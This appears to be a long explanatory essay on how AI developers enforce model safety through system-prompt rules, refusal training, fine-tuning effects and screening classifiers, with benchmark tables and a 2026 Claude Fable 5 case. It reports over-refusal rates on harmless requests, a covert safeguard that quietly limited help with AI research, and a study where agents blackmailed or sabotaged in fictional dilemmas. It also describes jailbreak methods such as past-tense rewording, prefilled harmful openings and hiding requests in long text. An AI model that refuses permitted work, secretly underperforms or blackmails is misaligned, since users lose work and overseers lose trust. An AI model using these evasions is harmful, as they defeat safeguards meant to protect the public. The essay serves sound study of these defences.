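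Claude's consumer prompt has a longer public record, because Anthropic publishes most of it. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, reads such a prompt as a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. The Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, published a few weeks after OpenAI had to roll back a flattering version of GPT-4o, ends with a rule against opening an answer with flattery. It also drops two older workarounds, one for counting letters and one for trick versions of well-known riddles. When Willison tested the new model without them, it counted the letters correctly but still got the riddle wrong, and restoring the old hint made no difference. A deleted rule can therefore mean that the model no longer makes the mistake, or only that the rule never did much to prevent it.

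Anthropic sometimes restores a rule it has removed. The prompt for Opus 4.6 included a rule against using "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". In April, Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that the rule was missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt and presumed that the new model no longer needed it. In September, the rule reappeared in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had in effect run the removal test on its own product, and at least one later model failed it.

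Prohibitions about harm and the law have grown. The prompt for Opus 4.7 greatly expanded the section on child safety and added one on disordered eating. Willison documents that the prompt for Fable 5.1 gained long passages against reproducing song lyrics, poems, artworks and characters, and a new paragraph on illegal drugs. After declining a request for lyrics, the model must keep declining narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. The passage appeared within days of reports that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, which Willison doubts is a coincidence. The same revision dropped rules against encouraging users to keep talking, which were meant to prevent them from depending on the chatbot. The published text leaves out blocks that the software adds for particular features, so the full prompt is longer.

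This is roughly what one would expect given the risks of removing each kind of rule. Developers can delete a rule about code comments and learn within days whether anything got worse. A rule against reproducing lyrics guards against a rare but serious failure, and no ordinary evaluation can show that it is safe to remove. The rules that matter most for safety are therefore the least likely to be removed, and they will compete with one another for some time.

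OpenAI made a related change to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which guides training and is not itself a system prompt. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The company wants models to exercise judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but it keeps firm safety boundaries. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds material on context, oversight and human agency.

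The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. If judgement is to replace rules, a model will need guidance in those cases.

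## Refusal training and what later training does to it

A rule in the system prompt stops working when someone deletes it. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the tendency to decline certain requests remains even when the prompt is empty. But any later change to the weights can also change the refusals.

### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix these pairs with ordinary conversations. For every example, the training program computes a loss,

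−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the request and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token (a word or part of a word) of the refusal. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which makes each token of the refusal more likely after that request and, with luck, after similar ones. This doesn't create a separate refusal component. The weights that produce refusals also produce answers to chemistry homework.

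Preference training instead compares a better and a worse answer to the same request, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only in response to answers the model itself produces. If the model always opens with a refusal, it gets no training on how to continue after a different opening.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can be trained to reason about a safety policy. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of a written safety policy in the system prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompt before training the model on this reasoning and these answers, so the model has to learn the policy and recall it unprompted. Finally, reinforcement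 learning rewards good answers, using a reward model that can consult the policy. Earlier methods used written principles only to label or score answers, so the model had to infer the rule from examples. A model trained on examples alone might learn to refuse anything about toxic gas, but one that has learned the policy could work out that a warning about cleaning products is allowed.

### The first few words

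Refusal training can change much less than it appears to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base versions that had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each, and at every position in the answer they measured how far the two versions disagreed about the next token. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

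*D* = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)],

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the chat and base versions give to each possible token *v*. It is zero when the versions agree completely. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so the chat model differed from the base model mainly in how it began.

A made-up example shows why this is enough to pass most tests. Suppose the base model starts a harmful answer 50% of the time and completes 80% of the answers it starts. The full harmful answer then appears 40% of the time. If training cuts the first rate to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the full answer appears only 0.08% of the time. But whenever something gets the model past the opening, it still completes the answer 80% of the time.

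Qi and colleagues confirmed that the opening has this much influence by starting the base models' answers with a refusal. The share of harmful answers from base Llama-2, which had no safety training, fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording of the refusal. Ordinary training is unlikely to change much beyond the opening, since people don't write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then becomes a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the way models continue their own text, and argues that training should connect recognising harm with recovering from it at any point in the answer.

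Qi and colleagues tested whether adding the missing examples would help. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with both a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained on harmless instructions paired with the model's original responses, which kept its other behaviour steady.

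| Test | Attack success, original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness, with its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the improvement was largest on the tests most like the new training examples, and the optimised prompts still worked about half as often as before.

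### Whether newer models are still shallow

Standard training still produced this shallow pattern in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version on three models. The staged version suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. The effect of safety training then spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards, so a wrong decision would presumably be hard to correct later in the answer.

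Whether a reasoning model will refuse can often be predicted as it starts to reason, even though reasoning models should do better because they have room to reconsider. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple probe on the internal states of four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at the first token of their reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state and not in the visible text.

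Many requests are obviously fine or obviously harmful, so an early prediction is not a fault in itself. But Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated several answers from each fragment, and the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. When the reasoning appeared to switch between refusing and answering, the outcome was already settled about 74% of the time. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

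Training on policy reasoning goes deeper but leaves some of the base model's behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models to teach six ordinary chat models to reason about safety policies. Many harmful requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced mostly safe ones when they sampled eight answers to each request. The unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to what the base model would have written. Picking the answer least like the base model's from each set of eight cut attack success by 28 to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but it also lowered the models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 8 to 11%.

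So the finding holds for 2026 models in a modified form. Newer training can affect a response well past its first words, but in the reasoning models Ri and colleagues tested, the decision still came early and rarely changed. All this evidence comes from open models. Repeating Qi and colleagues' measurement on a leading commercial model would require its base version, which outsiders don't normally have.

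Some evidence suggests that deeper refusals are achievable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm became easier to detect in models' internal states as a harmful answer went on, although the signal was strong only at markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The models had the information needed to stop but had not been trained to use it.

### Other wordings and other languages

Refusals often fail to carry over to requests that a person would consider identical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewriting a request in the past tense was enough to get around refusals. With 20 attempts per request, attack success rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet they note that preference training tends to carry over to other languages, which looks like a much bigger change,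 so it is hard to predict which variations a model will treat as the same request.

Those models are old, and developers have had two years to train against that weakness. But Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give a similar example from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that had learned to reason about the written policy. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that taught the model to judge the user's apparent intent rather than whether the content of the answer was dangerous.

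### What a later fine-tune does

Companies often fine-tune chat models for their own tasks, which can weaken refusals even when the new data are harmless. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and on school mathematics to only 3.3%. Gemma hardly changed on any of the three tasks. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of the answer kept Llama-2's rate at 3.2% or below. Performance on the new tasks fell little, except in mathematics, where it dropped about four points. These results support the view that fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly by changing how answers begin.

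The problem persists in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial losses after training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, though harmful data caused larger ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered. Earlier work on open models, reviewed in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), found that refusals can depend on a small part of a model's internal activity and largely disappear without it.

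Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German-language summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests afterwards, and how many more depended largely on which task came last. A developer who tests safety after the first fine-tune may therefore learn little about how safe the model is after the third.

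The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some safety examples into each new round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 such examples alongside 5,000 for the task, with 350 harmful requests that the model should refuse and 150 harmless ones that it should answer. Their loss had three parts:

*L* = *L*(task) + *β* · *L*(replay) + *α* · *M*.

The second part trains the model on the replay examples' answers. The third, *M*, is the mean squared difference between the new model's raw output scores and those of the original model on the same examples, so it rewards staying the same. Setting *α* or *β* to zero shows what each part does alone. For Mistral, the average changes from the original model were:

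| Replay method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the example answers (*β* = 1, *α* = 0) | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Staying close to the original model (*β* = 0, *α* = 1) | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Replay, in the first row, reduced harmful compliance by 51 points, but the false refusals in the last column are a serious drawback. For compliance to fall that far, the original Mistral must have complied with more than half of the harmful requests, so replay taught it many new refusals and was not really preserving its original behaviour. The second method mostly kept whatever safety the model started with, which is useful only if that was good enough. Using both methods produced fewer false refusals than replay alone.

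Developers can also choose the new training data more carefully. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the examples producing the largest changes to the weights caused most of the damage. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5.6 times as often after ordinary fine-tuning as after fine-tuning without those examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of the forgetting that commonly occurs when a model learns tasks one after another, and applies existing remedies for it.

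### When safety updates pull against each other

A developer's next fine-tune may itself be a safety patch. Most experiments follow safety training with an ordinary task, so they provide only indirect evidence about successive safety updates. But the clash between two prompt rules about cleaning products could also occur in training. A developer might respond to complaints about refusals by training the model to answer questions about these products, then train it to refuse more chemistry questions after someone obtains instructions for making a toxic gas. Both updates change the same weights, and each team tests for the failure it was asked to fix.

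*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies how training a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones. Conversely, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay examples caused a great many false refusals, even though three in ten of those examples showed the model answering a harmless request.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, distinguishes conflicts between new preferences and old safety norms from ordinary forgetting. When a model forgets a fact, it has clearly lost something it should have kept. When new preferences conflict with old safety norms, someone has to decide which should take priority, and a method that always preserves old behaviour will sometimes preserve the wrong behaviour.

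Keeping the rules outside the weights avoids part of the problem. *BabelSafe* (2026) trained a separate classifier that takes its policy as input each time it runs. After a second round of rules, the classifier scored 0.97 out of 1 on plain requests for both old and new rules. A chat model could take its policy as input too, but the policy would then have all the difficulties of a long prompt.

### False refusals that come from the model

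Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks and reported the refusal rate for each benchmark. The first three columns below cover harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and the last covers harmful prompts. A response counted as a refusal only if two other models both judged it to be one. The figures date from August 2026.

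| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

These figures include only refusals that the model wrote itself. Classifiers blocked about as many of the prompts sent to Opus 5 as the model refused, including 34.6% of those in HarmBench, so Opus 5's last figure makes it look more permissive than the whole product is.

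XSTest, an older benchmark, is nearly solved, so its results alone understate how often models still refuse harmless prompts. The newer benchmarks contain prompts selected or written to provoke false refusals, so their rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. In four of the models, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. From Gemini 3 Flash through Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini to Haiku 4.5, refusals of harmful prompts rise from 82.2% to 98.4%, and false refusals on FalseReject rise from 15.2% to 45.2%. GPT-5.6 sol is an exception, since it refused fewer harmful prompts than Gemini 3 Flash and more harmless ones.

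Specialists can have legitimate requests refused much more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts and found three that refused more than half of the legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. Some of these refusals may have come from classifiers rather than the model itself, but whatever their source, they didn't become more frequent as the risk increased.

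To try to fix the tense problem, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on mixtures of refusals and ordinary conversations. They then measured how often attacks succeeded over 20 attempts and how often the model refused borderline but harmless requests. Their data are enough to work through the trade-off for a hypothetical 10,000 sensitive requests, of which 100 come from people who mean harm and will try 20 times.

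| Refusals in the training mix | Attack success | False refusals | Harms missed out of 100 | Harmless requests refused out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% | 74 | 297 |
| 2% | 24% | 6% | 24 | 594 |
| 5% | 0% | 22% | 0 | 2,178 |
| 10% | 2% | 32% | 2 | 3,168 |
| 30% | 0% | 61% | 0 | 6,039 |

The first step prevents 50 harms at the price of 297 more false refusals, or about 6 for each harm. Going from 2% to 5% prevents the remaining 24 and costs 1,584 more, or 66 for each. Beyond that, the developer pays for nothing. In general, if a share *π* of requests is harmful, and a patch lowers the miss rate by Δ*m* while raising the false refusal rate by Δ*f*, it is worth having when one missed harm is at least

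(1 − *π*) Δ*f* / (*π* Δ*m*)

times as bad as one false refusal. For help with a biological weapon, 66 is cheap. For a rude limerick it is absurd. The result also depends heavily on *π*, which developers can only estimate, and the test used just 50 harmful requests, so an observed rate of 0% could easily hide a true rate of a few per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that the model must either refuse or comply. OpenAI dropped that assumption for GPT-5. In the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe, one reward model scores an answer's safety *s* from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness *h*, and the final reward is

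*r* = *h* · *s*.

Suppose a user asks how mixing two cleaners produces a toxic gas, and each response is scored by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety. With invented numbers, a flat refusal scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 because it is safe but nearly useless. Instructions for producing the gas score 1 × 0 = 0. An explanation of the danger and what to do after an accident might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so training favours it over the other two.

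OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained one, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's mistakes tended to be milder, but it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. The method changes the reward that taught the model to judge by appearances, so it comes closer to fixing the root cause than training on more refusals would.

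### Can training generalise beyond its examples?

OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalised strongly to situations outside the training data, which would mean the model did more than memorise cases. It also reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. The claim of generalisation needs some qualification, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's change of tense still worked on 78% of requests to o1-preview, an early model in the o1 series, though its answers were often less specific than those of older models.

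Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Patching the model with training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the assistant's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

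Quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice without acting or using tools, worked even better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the rate to about 1%, while the near-identical scenarios took around 85 million tokens to do the same. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

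Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The patch had removed the blackmail that would have alerted developers to the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak.

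*Model spec midtraining* also supports this idea. The method trains a model on documents explaining how it should behave and why, before the usual fine-tuning on examples. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could generalise to different values depending on which explanation they had been trained on, so examples alone evidently don't determine what a model learns from them.

Neither of these studies is mainly about refusals. The Anthropic experiments measured what a model did when its own goals conflicted with ethics, and did not involve users rewording a request until it worked. Teaching reasons may well help against such users too. But when Ri and colleagues tested several training methods meant to make reasoning models deliberate about safety, the models mostly just refused more harmless requests, with no real increase in deliberation.

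## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Unlike refusal training, a classifier doesn't change the main model's weights, and developers can retrain or replace the classifier within weeks. But the main model can still do everything the classifier blocks. If a harmful request gets past the classifier, often only the model's refusal training can stop it.

### From a written list to a blocked answer

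*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Anthropic starts with a constitution, here a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. (Anthropic uses the same word for its separate statement of Claude's values.) The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of the properties of household chemicals and forbids content on acquiring or purifying restricted ones. A question about which cleaning products must never be mixed is therefore allowed. Listing allowed content helps to limit false refusals because it produces harmless training examples close to the boundary.

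A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software produces more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them as known jailbreaks do, and an automated attacker generates further disguises. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless material from contractors. The developer doesn't have to collect examples of real misuse, and can edit the list and generate a new set when a new danger appears.

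Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on these examples. The input classifier scores the request. The output classifier scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

*L* = *λ* · *L*(text) + Σₜ *B*(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, and *B* grows as the estimate moves away from *y*. *L*(text) is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps to prevent overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight. Because the estimates arrive early, the software can cut an answer off partway through.

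The scores have no effect until someone chooses a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within a fixed limit on false refusals. On a public collection of multi-turn chats, for example, the classifiers could raise the rate of false refusals by at most half a percentage point. Setting that limit is a policy decision that training data can't settle.

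### Probes and two-stage designs

Running a second language model over every message is expensive. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. At each token it calculates

*p*ₜ = *σ*(*z*ₜ), with *z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*,

where *h*ₜ is the main model's internal activity, *w* and *b* come from training, and *σ* turns the raw score *z*ₜ into a probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the cost for a mid-sized open model. (This is a different Cunningham from the one who coined "technical debt".) A probe that reads all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small language model needs about 8 billion.

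A naive probe raises too many false alarms, since one alarming word can push the score over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score over 16 tokens during training. They also weight each position's share of the loss by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ),

where *z̄* is the averaged score. Positions where the probe is confident of harm then carry most of the weight. When an answer starts innocently and turns harmful later, training doesn't punish the probe for rating the opening as harmless. When a harmless answer sets off one confident false alarm, training punishes that heavily.

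In a two-stage design, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. Anthropic's version uses a probe first and then a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For the requests that reach the second stage, the final raw score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

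### One harmful request in 100,000

Percentages this small can still mean that nearly everyone a classifier blocks is innocent. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks about 100 harmless ones (99,999 × 0.001) and at most one harmful one. If it catches 95% of harmful requests, it blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one caught. In general the ratio is

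(1 − *π*) *f* / (*π* *t*),

where *π* is again the share of requests that are harmful, *f* is the false-positive rate and *t* is the share of harmful requests caught. Improving *t* from 95% to 100% only lowers the ratio from 105 to 100, while halving *f* halves it. To block just one harmless request for each harmful one, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001%.

As with refusal training, whether these wrongful blocks are justified depends on the harm prevented, and a fallback makes them less disruptive. The example also shows why two stages work so well. If the probe blocked everything it now escalates, it would block about 5,500 requests for each harmful one. The second stage flags only about 50 of those 5,500. It can therefore be wrong about nearly 1% of what reaches it while the system wrongly flags no more than 0.05% of all traffic.

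False refusals fall unevenly on users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the probe Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose chemists send 1% of all requests and receive half of the 50 blocks in every 100,000 requests. Then 25 of their 1,000 requests are blocked, or 2.5%, which is fifty times the average the developer reports.

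### How the classifiers did in tests

In the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted a method that answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

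Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version with a longer list of what is allowed, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. On computer-generated jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical weapons, the guarded system blocked 95%, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. These are good results, but the people who had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked this version, and the refusal figure rests on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With the prototype's broader list, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

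Further testing exposed a weakness in having separate classifiers for the request and the answer. The input classifier could miss a harmful request scattered through a long harmless text, and the output classifier could miss an answer that made sense only alongside the request. Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less. Their solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. The table below compares the old design with three successors. Costs are relative to the old design, and a serious jailbreak is one that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

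| Design | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small and the designs guarded different models. If the final system were only as robust as the old one, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design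 in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The difference is smaller in their own table, which lists the old design at 0.073%. The table also shows that the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic announced new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, Fable 5 fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers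 that Anthropic had tuned these safeguards "first for robustness". A classifier could fire in the middle of an answer, and Opus 4.8 could then continue from what Fable 5 had written.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the safety margin behind this tuning. Suppose an openly harmful request scores 0.9, and a disguise lowers its score to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.4 would still block it. The lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model to release the model's other abilities sooner.

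In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability). Professional testers do this too, but Fable 5's classifiers should block it.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow this, but the margin blocks a large fraction of it.
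- Benign use, such as debugging, which the classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

Early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. The 0.05% figure for Sonnet 4.5 counts requests rather than sessions, so the two aren't comparable. A session of 20 requests, each with a 0.25% chance of setting off a classifier, has about a 5% chance of at least one fallback. The classifiers affected some kinds of work far more than others. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

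Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, on "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up competitors that might have weaker safeguards. After an outcry, it apologised and announced on 11 June that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 now presents the visible version as the safeguard in use, but its chapter on the model's welfare keeps some material on the earlier one.

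Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and would cause very few false positives. The argument has some force, since attackers learn a lot from seeing which attempts fail. But users who don't know about a safeguard can't report its mistakes, so only Anthropic could check its claim about false positives. A researcher might also have blamed the model for a poor answer that the safeguard had caused. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

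### The reported bypass and its patch

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

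Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique had got into the safety margin but had not reached the harmful requests beyond it. A wide margin has that advantage, but it also makes communication harder, because an outsider who gets past a classifier can't easily tell whether the blocked material was dangerous or only close to something dangerous.

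Anthropic patched the bypass anyway by training a new classifier that blocked it in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained the classifier to block "the specific technique" in Amazon's report, so blocking 99% of attempts with that technique is about the least one would expect. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, how much they varied, or whether anyone had tried to defeat the new classifier itself. It also did not report whether related techniques still worked, which is what the variation test would measure. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about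 the safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the patch added.

Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false refusals either. Even a small increase matters in a product that many people use for programming. If the patch wrongly flagged another 0.1% of coding requests, a million such requests would produce 1,000 more fallbacks. Anthropic itself said that the behaviour the patch blocked gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

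### Rebuilding the biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious expert substantial help and because harmful biology is hard to distinguish from medicine. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

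On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a replacement classifier. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier on it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and professionals had to wait for verified access.

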